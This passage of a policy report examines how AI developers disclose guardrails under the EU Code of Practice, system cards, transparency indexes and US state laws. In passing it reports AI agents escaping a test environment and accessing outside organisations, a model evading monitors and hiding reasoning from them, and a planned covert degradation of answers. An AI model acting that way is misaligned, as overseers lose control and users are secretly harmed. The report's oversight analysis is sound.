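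A plan like this is useful because the company writes it before it is under pressure to launch. When the model is ready, the AI Office can compare the company's actions with the plan. The company must also review the Framework at least once a year and record any departures from it.

In the Framework, the company has to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The levels of risk, which the Code calls tiers, must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Our company might define a tier as the model succeeding in five out of ten simulated break-ins. This measures what the model can do, but the Code doesn't require a number for how well the classifier must work. The company has to justify its tiers and leave a safety margin in case people get round the safeguards, but it could do both without committing to a maximum miss rate. It also sets the tiers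 itself, much as providers of high-risk systems choose their own test thresholds.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and has assessed the model again.

The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and attempts to fine-tune them away. The Code's examples include input and output filters, refusal training and staged access, but none is compulsory. Which safeguards count as appropriate depends partly on how the company releases the model, as it does under the nudification ban.

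The company must test how far its safeguards work as planned, how far people have bypassed them or switched them off, and how likely they are to weaken in future. The more its case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the testing must be. These requirements cover operating effectiveness in more depth than Annex IV does for high-risk systems.

### What the Model Report must say

The company then compiles its evidence in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must describe "all safety mitigations implemented", explain how they meet the robustness requirement, and give their limitations. It must also list the versions of the model and the differences between their safeguards, so a company that describes the classifier must also mention the version that vetted firms use without it.

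The company would explain how the guardrails work by describing where the classifier acts and what it blocks. It must also supply the system prompt and the topics it intends the model to refuse. The Code doesn't specifically require the classifier's threshold or false alarm rate, but the company must keep a more detailed description of its safeguards for at least ten years, and the AI Office can ask for it.

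The report must contain all relevant test results and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also compare the model's risk at full ability with its risk once the safeguards are in place. Officials can use this comparison to decide what to examine first. For example, if the model could break into most small firms' networks without safeguards, the case for release depends almost entirely on the classifier.

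The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can show whether the test attacks were realistic, but they reveal little about how often the classifier fails. If it misses 4% of attacks, five random samples have only about an 18% chance of including a miss. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to spot later. Our company might admit that its classifier often misses an attack that the user splits into harmless-looking pieces. Any classifier good enough to deploy has some known weakness, so an official should be suspicious of an empty limitations section.

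The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The company must attach any reports the evaluators have made available, or explain why there was no outside evaluation. The evaluators can tell the AI Office directly how much access they had, which makes it harder for the company to exaggerate. The official needs to check whether the evaluators tested the classifier or only whether the model can break into networks.

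Finally, the company must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The second requirement is probably the most useful in the report. The company might write that its justification fails if someone can jailbreak the model into producing working attack code in under ten hours. If a researcher then does it in three, the company can't easily argue that the result doesn't matter.

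### Deadlines, updates and the public summary

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Finalise its Framework | At least two weeks before the model's release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model |
| Give the AI Office the Framework | Within five business days of finalising it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith |
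| Update the report when a deliberate change to the model undermines the case for release | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model | Within five days of learning that the model was involved |

A company that delays its Model Report must send an interim report, which gives the company's reasons for accepting the risk but need not describe the safeguards. The AI Office may therefore receive the company's conclusion three weeks before it sees most of the evidence, while the public is already using the model.

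Between the six-monthly updates, a company must revise the report if it has reason to believe something has "materially undermined" its case for release. The cause might be a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better test method that casts doubt on earlier results. It is less clear whether a company must also revise the report when it loosens a guardrail, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks. If the change removed only false alarms, the company could reasonably argue that its case still held. Each update needs a date, a version number and a list of changes, so an official can at least tell which version of a guardrail the report describes.

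The public may see much less than the AI Office. A signatory must publish a summary of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Model Report summary describes the risk assessment and safeguards at a high level, and the signatory can remove details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Some signatories would publish similar material anyway, in system cards or under California's parallel rules.

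### What the AI Office can do with a weak report

If our company wrote that its classifier "reliably blocks" attack code but gave no miss rate, the AI Office would probably begin by talking to the company. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice and has held them with providers since 2025.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also had formal powers to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. A company that ignores a request for information gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. In September a Commission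 spokesman said it could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The best way to test a claim that a classifier "reliably blocks" something would be to attack the classifier and count the misses, but that takes skilled people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

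The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She didn't name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A good Model Report would answer many of these questions, so perhaps some companies had not sent one, or the AI Office wanted more than the reports contained.

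Other requests followed two incidents in the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

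People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal basis is uncertain because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Code is clearer, since its signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. It also lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, among the measures to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. If OpenAI described its sandboxes in a Model Report, the AI Office can now compare that description with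 a known failure, but the public can't because the report is confidential.

### Confidentiality and candour

Critics object that nobody outside the company and the AI Office can check these reports. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including test results, according to Uuk.

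More staff would help, but officials would still miss the faults that many people find in AI products without being paid to look. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its classifier works in every official EU language, and a student in Malta discovers that it ignores requests in Maltese. If the claim were public, she could show that it was false. Because it isn't, she may assume the company never meant to cover Maltese and not report the problem.

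The argument for confidentiality is that it lets companies be candid. A company that had to publish its Model Report would have good reason to leave out its classifier's worst weakness, because attackers, competitors and people suing the company would read the report. The Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, and under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

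This is a strong argument for withholding an unfixed jailbreak, but a weak one for withholding facts that are easy to discover, such as which languages the guardrails cover. Even if the report is confidential, the company still has reason to be guarded, because the AI Office can use the report as grounds for an investigation. A company that doubts that its safeguards are adequate may word the report as carefully as it would a statement to the press.

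The Code does give some outsiders a way to test the product. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. An evaluator could run the same attacks on both versions to measure how much the safeguards contribute. The company chooses the evaluators using published criteria. It can't retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could publish a miss rate of 20% for our company's classifier, but unless the company has published its own figure, only the AI Office could tell whether that rate contradicts the Model Report.

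## Model cards and system cards

Model cards and system cards are public, so a student in Malta could check whether a company had promised that its classifier works in Maltese. But developers first wrote them for much simpler AI than today's chatbots, and the original format left little room to describe guardrails.

### The original model card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people to be able to compare models on fairness as well as the usual performance measures, and hoped to help policymakers work out what to ask about a model. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), they intended the card to be a page or two long, with separate results for cultural, demographic and physical groups and for combinations of groups. A smile detector might be right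 95% of the time overall but much less often for elderly men, and a single figure would not show the difference.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections. Seven identify the model and its intended uses, describe its training data and how the developer tested it, and report the results for different groups and conditions. The other two cover ethical considerations and caveats. Guardrails fit most naturally under ethical considerations, where, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers discuss the risks they foresee and how they have reduced them. A developer could fill in every section of the card with only one sentence about filters.

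Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the format with the first two model cards, which described two real models, a smile detector and a classifier that detects toxic comments. The classifier can act as a guardrail, for example by filtering what readers post on a website. The format suits classifiers well because it covers a classifier's purpose, the data the developer tested it on, and its error rate for each group. The developer of the homework chatbot could write a two-page card for the chatbot's filter alone, with miss rates for each language and kind of harm. Parents would probably learn more from that than from a much longer card for the language model behind the chatbot.

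### One model, several sets of guardrails

A model card describes a model, but most guardrails are part of the product built on it. Suppose a company sells the same language model to the homework chatbot's developer, a law firm and a games studio. The developer filters every answer, the law firm uses no filter, and the studio blocks only slurs. The company's model card could be accurate without describing what any of these customers' users will experience.

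A developer can also sell one model with different guardrails, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, which have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), Mythos also powers Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. A firm without direct access to Mythos can therefore still use it for that purpose.

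System prompt instructions also affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that the Mythos 5.1 model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A company that builds a chatbot on the model with its own system prompt may not get the same improvement.

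System cards are meant to close this gap by reporting on the model together with the products that use it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes separate tests of how the model treats teenagers. OpenAI ran these with its under-18 protections switched on, although it ran its main jailbreak tests without production safeguards. The under-18 protections include training the model to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers, and product features such as limits on sensitive content, break reminders and parental controls. The results are therefore closer to what a teenager would experience than results from the model alone would be. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so it warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

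A developer can also extend a system card when it builds new products on the same model. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day without supervision needs different guardrails from a chat product, even if both use the same model.

This approach depends on the reader knowing which guardrails were on during each test. Anthropic says that every section of the Fable 5.1 card states which version it tested, which helps. But the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. Anthropic probably means that Mythos lacks the extra safeguards it puts on Fable. The card also mentions a "helpful-only" version made during training, which has no safeguards at all. A short list of the safeguards on each version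 would show readers which ones applied in each test.

### What three developers' cards contain

The table below compares guardrail descriptions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Anthropic column covers Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks, as the card's executive summary presents them. The OpenAI column covers Astra's misalignment monitor.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, publishes its full test results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. The Google column therefore gives the general contents that the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) sets out, not the details of one guardrail.

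| Element | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards | OpenAI, Astra misalignment monitor | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Classifiers block risky exchanges | A monitor checks the model's work when it uses tools, and can pause it | "Mitigation approaches", in summary |
| Coverage | Requests with both defensive and criminal uses, but not the search for vulnerabilities in source code | Misaligned behaviour while the model uses tools | Gemini models, including their known limitations |
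| Rates | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, but more frequent blocks than on Claude Opus 5 | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | "Safety performance", in summary |
| Known failures | Blocks some harmless and borderline work | Can act too late; Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in tests that instruct it to | "Known limitations" |
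| Products covered | Fable 5.1, with looser rules planned for vetted users of Mythos 5.1 | ChatGPT and Codex, but not Chat Completions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, as of February 2026 |

The two September descriptions are much more specific than "advanced filters", and someone could prove parts of them wrong. If Fable 5.1 refused to look for vulnerabilities in a customer's source code, the customer would have evidence against Anthropic's description of its coverage. A business can tell from OpenAI's exclusion of Chat Completions exactly where it would need its own monitor.

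The rates are less useful. Anthropic's comparison with Fable 5 would be true whether false alarms had fallen by 5% or 90%. The company also defines a false alarm as a block on a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". If it intends to block all virology questions of a certain kind, blocking a vaccine researcher who asks one counts as a success, even though the researcher would see it as a false alarm.

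An earlier figure has a similar problem. At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Users can estimate from this roughly how often they might notice the safeguards, but it is neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate. Suppose the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions, and one session in a thousand contained something that Anthropic meant to catch. At most one trigger in forty would then be correct, and the figure would not show how many of the sessions with such content the safeguards had missed.

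OpenAI's figure for the monitor could also mislead. Astra may have received half as many serious flags because it misbehaves less, or because it is better at avoiding detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, which supports the first explanation. But OpenAI found that Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. To distinguish between the two explanations, OpenAI could plant known misbehaviour among the coding tasks and report what share the monitor catches for each model.

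Some of the card's other figures are easier to interpret. Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material, against 96.23% for Sol, so its miss rate was about eighteen times lower. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that it had not used in training. It also reports how well Astra withstands repeated attempts by an attacker who can adapt, counting Astra as successful only if every attempt fails. However, these tests all measure Astra's trained behaviour and don't show how much the classifiers add.

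OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the company changed the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the major system cards, praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly and noted that the change only partly solved the problem (Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Few companies volunteer that a new model is worse than the old one at something their customers care about, so the admission makes the rest of the card somewhat more credible.

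A model card can give detailed results but omit what result would have changed the company's decision. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on a biology task. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was still below its higher threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Unless it sets a number in advance, a company can publish steadily worsening results and reach the same conclusion each time.

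Cards are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because its tests, graders and policies change. It retests some older models for each new card, so a reader comparing Sol with Astra should use the Sol figures in the Astra card, not the ones OpenAI published when it launched Sol.

### Surveys that score disclosure

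Several research projects score how much developers disclose. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For its first edition, in October 2023, the researchers defined 100 indicators, covering matters such as the data, labour and computing that went into a model. They scored ten companies on public information and sent them the scores for rebuttal before publication. For the May 2024 edition, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, notes that companies disclosed new information in those reports and set up internal processes to prepare them.

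The change of method affects comparisons between the two early editions. In 2023 the index measured what outsiders could find, and in 2024 it measured what companies would report when asked. A company's score could therefore rise because it had become more open in general, or because it had been asked for the information directly.

The rebuttal stage corrects errors in only one direction, because a company has every reason to object if the researchers overlook something it has published but little reason to point out that they gave it too much credit.

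The AI Agent Index is closer to the subject of guardrails because it examines products instead of companies or models. An agent's safety depends heavily on which tools it can use and when it has to ask permission, and its developer may have bought the model from someone else. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used public information and letters from developers to record each system's components, uses and risk management, including its guardrails. It found that developers gave plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety.

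*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with information on each in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. Its researchers chose depth over breadth, reasoning that the most widely used agents affect the most people. This leaves out many small products, such as an agent that a tiny company sells to dentists, and their guardrails may get no outside attention.

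*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models. This gives developers a commercial reason to write a card, but no particular reason to include the weaknesses of their guardrails unless the people downloading the models look for that information.

None of this scoring checks whether a disclosure is true. If an index awards a point for publishing a filter's miss rate, a company that measures 4% and publishes 4% gets the same point as one that measures 20% and publishes 4%. A company that measures 20% and publishes 20% gets it too. An index can still help to expose a false figure, because outside testers can compare a published figure with their own results. But a high score means only that a company has made many claims, and a buyer would be wrong to treat it as a safety rating.

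#### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a narrower proposed standard for what developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors independently extended a co-author's earlier checklist to cover shortcomings they had seen in recent cards, and outside experts then reviewed the draft. A card earns 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets, and 0 for each it doesn't meet.

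Suppose a criterion requires the card to identify the model version tested and the safeguards that were active. A card that gives both would score 1 point, one that names the version but not the safeguards would score 0.5, and one that refers only to "our latest model" would score 0. Without this information, readers can misinterpret a result. For example, if a model refuses to answer 60% of the questions in a weapons test, its low score may be evidence that the refusals work, but not of how much the model knows.

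The standard's designers tried to keep it practical for developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three cards from the spring of 2025, partly to find out which recommendations would be hard to follow. Those cards came out before the standard, so their developers could not have written them to meet it.

STREAM grades how clearly a developer reports a test, so a developer could earn full marks for reporting a poor test clearly. Clear reporting is still an improvement, because it lets an expert see what is wrong with the test. STREAM also covers tests of dangerous abilities, so a card could score well and still describe its filters badly. A similar checklist for guardrails would include the elements of a testable description, such as the decision rule and the number of prompts used to calculate each rate.

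### Late cards and revised guardrails

A card is most useful on the day a product becomes available, when users know least about it. Google missed that date with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told reporters that a card for the model was "forthcoming". According to Fortune (2025), it had still not appeared a week later, although the public could already use the model. The card that followed was six pages long, and Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called its safety information "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report when the final version was ready.

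A full report on an unfinished model may soon be out of date, as Google argues, but people who use a preview face the same risks as people who use the final version. A company could reasonably publish a short card first, if it covers the guardrails in use at the time. Even a card published on time can omit the version a customer buys, for instance if the company sells a more powerful edition alongside the one it tested.

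Versions can be hard to follow even when the developer is open about them. In a footnote to a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google DeepMind explained that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The name "Preview" now referred to a newer version, dated 05-06. An April report that the Preview refused a certain request would therefore seem, by mid-May, to be about the newer version.

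Developers often describe a new model's guardrails by referring to an earlier model's. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) states that the approach to safety for GPT-5.2 was "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This avoids repetition, but readers have to consult two more documents and guess which parts of the approach changed.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote in September that the new model had "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". But Anthropic had loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, so the sentence could refer to the strict June safeguards or the looser August ones. Giving the safeguards their own version number would remove the doubt.

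#### The safeguard on page 13

The most revealing revision so far concerned a guardrail that users could hardly have discovered themselves. Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, that it would make Claude less effective at helping people develop leading AI models, for example when they asked about training infrastructure or chip design. Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

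Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic planned to subtly lower the quality of these answers. A programmer would have received worse code with no indication why. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile".

By 11 June Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, and had rewritten the description. In the changelog at the front of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic notes that an earlier version of the card described the initial safeguard. It also lists the individual edits, including the removal of a footnote that applied only to the old version.

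Readers of page 13 learned of the plan on the first day. Testing would have struggled to reveal it, because a tester who received poor code could not easily have told deliberate sabotage from an ordinary mistake. Other companies may wrongly conclude that they should leave such descriptions out. Anthropic could have avoided two days of bad publicity by omitting the paragraph, and perhaps nobody would have found the safeguard for months.

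Changelogs make revisions like this one visible. According to OpenAI's log for the Astra card, the company corrected health results on 22 September that a faulty configuration had distorted. Earlier that month, it removed a chart to reduce confusion. The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows that, the day after publishing the card in April, the company removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model.

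A log depends on the developer's honesty, though. If a company quietly changed "blocks" to "aims to block", readers would notice only if somebody had kept the earlier text. Willison's long quotation happens to preserve the wording that Anthropic replaced in June. Developers could keep every dated version of a card online so that readers don't have to rely on copies like this. Customers could then also show what a product's maker had promised when they bought it.

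### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer's input filters, monitors and account bans don't apply to these copies because they operate on the developer's servers. The downloaded model keeps its trained behaviour, including its refusals, but a user may be able to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

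*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for open models, recommends that a model card cover risks and mitigations as well as evaluations and intended uses. For an open-weight model, the card needs to separate the mitigations that are part of the weights from those that the user has to install. If the developer offers a safety classifier as a separate download, the statement "the model comes with a safety classifier" could be true of the release even though most copies in use run without it.

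A refusal rate measured on an open-weight model may not hold after a user fine-tunes it. Suppose the model's card reports that it refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests. This result is relevant to a school that plans to run the model unchanged, but it is a much weaker guide to how the model will behave after someone who wants the harmful answers spends an afternoon fine-tuning it. To test for this, the developer could fine-tune a copy itself and report how many of the same requests it still refuses, along with the time and money the fine-tuning took. The developer could also report what the model can do without its refusals, since it has to assume that some users will remove them.

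A model card can also be wrong about a modified copy of the model. The framework requires an open licence for the card, so people who alter a model may reuse the original text and adapt it to their version. This is convenient for someone who has taught the model Welsh and changed little else. But if the extra training has weakened the refusals and nobody has repeated the tests, the copied card may still list 970 refusals out of 1,000. Anyone who publishes a modified model should rerun the safety tests, or delete the old results and state that they apply only to the original.

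## Laws in the United States and China

Developers published the first model cards and system cards voluntarily. California now requires the largest AI companies to publish some of the same information, and can fine them if it is materially false. In China, companies file a description and test results with the authorities, and a national standard sets the scores a model should reach. A company with a weak guardrail can therefore comply with California's law by describing the guardrail honestly, but it would still fail the Chinese standard if its model scored too low.

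### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making California the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A model trained with less computing could be just as dangerous, so a state department must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change these definitions.

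California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in a database of AI laws, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the mitigations the company will apply, how it judges whether those are adequate, and how it uses outside evaluators. Guardrails belong under mitigations. The company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, much as signatories of the EU Code of Practice do, so a framework that promised only a keyword filter could still comply if the company ran the filter.

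The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Age gates, deepfake filters and suicide protocols are outside the definition.

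When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must also publish a transparency report. The report covers the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

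None of these items is a miss rate or a decision rule. The report can also leave out which languages the classifier supports, because the entry on languages covers those that the model supports. The student in Malta could learn from the report that the model supports Maltese, but not whether the classifier does.

#### False statements

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a blog post, because it isn't limited to the required documents. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exemption during negotiations and also cut the maximum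 penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

Suppose a company writes that its classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, after it blocked 990 of 1,000 in a test. An engineer then relaxes the threshold and the rate drops to 80%. The original statement was probably made in good faith. If an executive who knows about the drop repeats the 99% figure at a press conference, the exemption shouldn't apply. The case would be hardest if the new rate was on an internal dashboard that nobody had looked at, because the dispute would then be about what was reasonable.

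If the company had written only that it had "strong protections", the attorney general would have little to disprove. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That seems right for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. Companies can't stay silent on the ten subjects in the framework, but they can be vague about them. The law also penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives it another reason to be vague. A company that waits five months to retest its classifier breaks the law if it promised to retest every three months, but probably not if it promised "regular" testing.

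Two other provisions make false statements easier to catch. A developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Those employees may be the only people who have seen the logs needed to check a claim about a classifier's real-world miss rate.

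The law bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers. California would need another statute to fine a smaller one for the same kind of false statement.

### Companion chatbots and SB 243

A second Californian law, SB 243, covers chatbots that people use for company. An operator must not let a companion chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The operator must also have a way to direct users to crisis helplines and must publish the protocol on its website, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

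An operator could publish something like "we show resources where appropriate", which nobody could prove false. A better protocol might state that when a user writes in English or Spanish that they want to die, the chatbot stops any roleplay and gives a crisis line number in the same reply. A parent could check that in a minute, and if the chatbot carried on with the roleplay, they would have evidence that the protocol had failed.

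According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, operators must also report every year from 1 July 2027 to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and the office will post data from the reports. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages. Under SB 53 only the attorney general can sue, so many more people could challenge a false or useless suicide protocol than a false claim about bioweapons.

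An earlier version of the bill required regular independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It also required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law doesn't require audits, and the main figure operators must report is the number of times they referred users to crisis services. A high number of referrals could mean that detection works well or that many users are in distress. The number of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have been much closer to a count of failures.

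### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act changed from a law about risk to one about disclosure. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A developer with poor guardrails could have broken that law even if it described them honestly. The final version drops this prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

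The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the contents of the transparency report, and the ban on false statements with its good-faith exemption. The table shows the main differences.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten |
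| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years |
| Power to add reporting rules | Limited | A new office in the Department of Financial Services may require more reporting or publication |

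The words "in detail" could matter because a framework that describes its mitigations as "appropriate safeguards" arguably describes an approach but does not seem to describe anything in detail. The new office could also set the required level of detail by rule, for instance by requiring miss rates. The amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a company with billions in revenue may worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

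### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. In January 2026, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested that it might use its own powers to pre-empt state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others opposed this in a letter (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)).

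An executive order can't override a state law; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. New York finished amending its law three months after the order. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Even if both laws were no longer in force, states could still use their general consumer protection laws, which long predate AI and don't single it out.

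### Deception law

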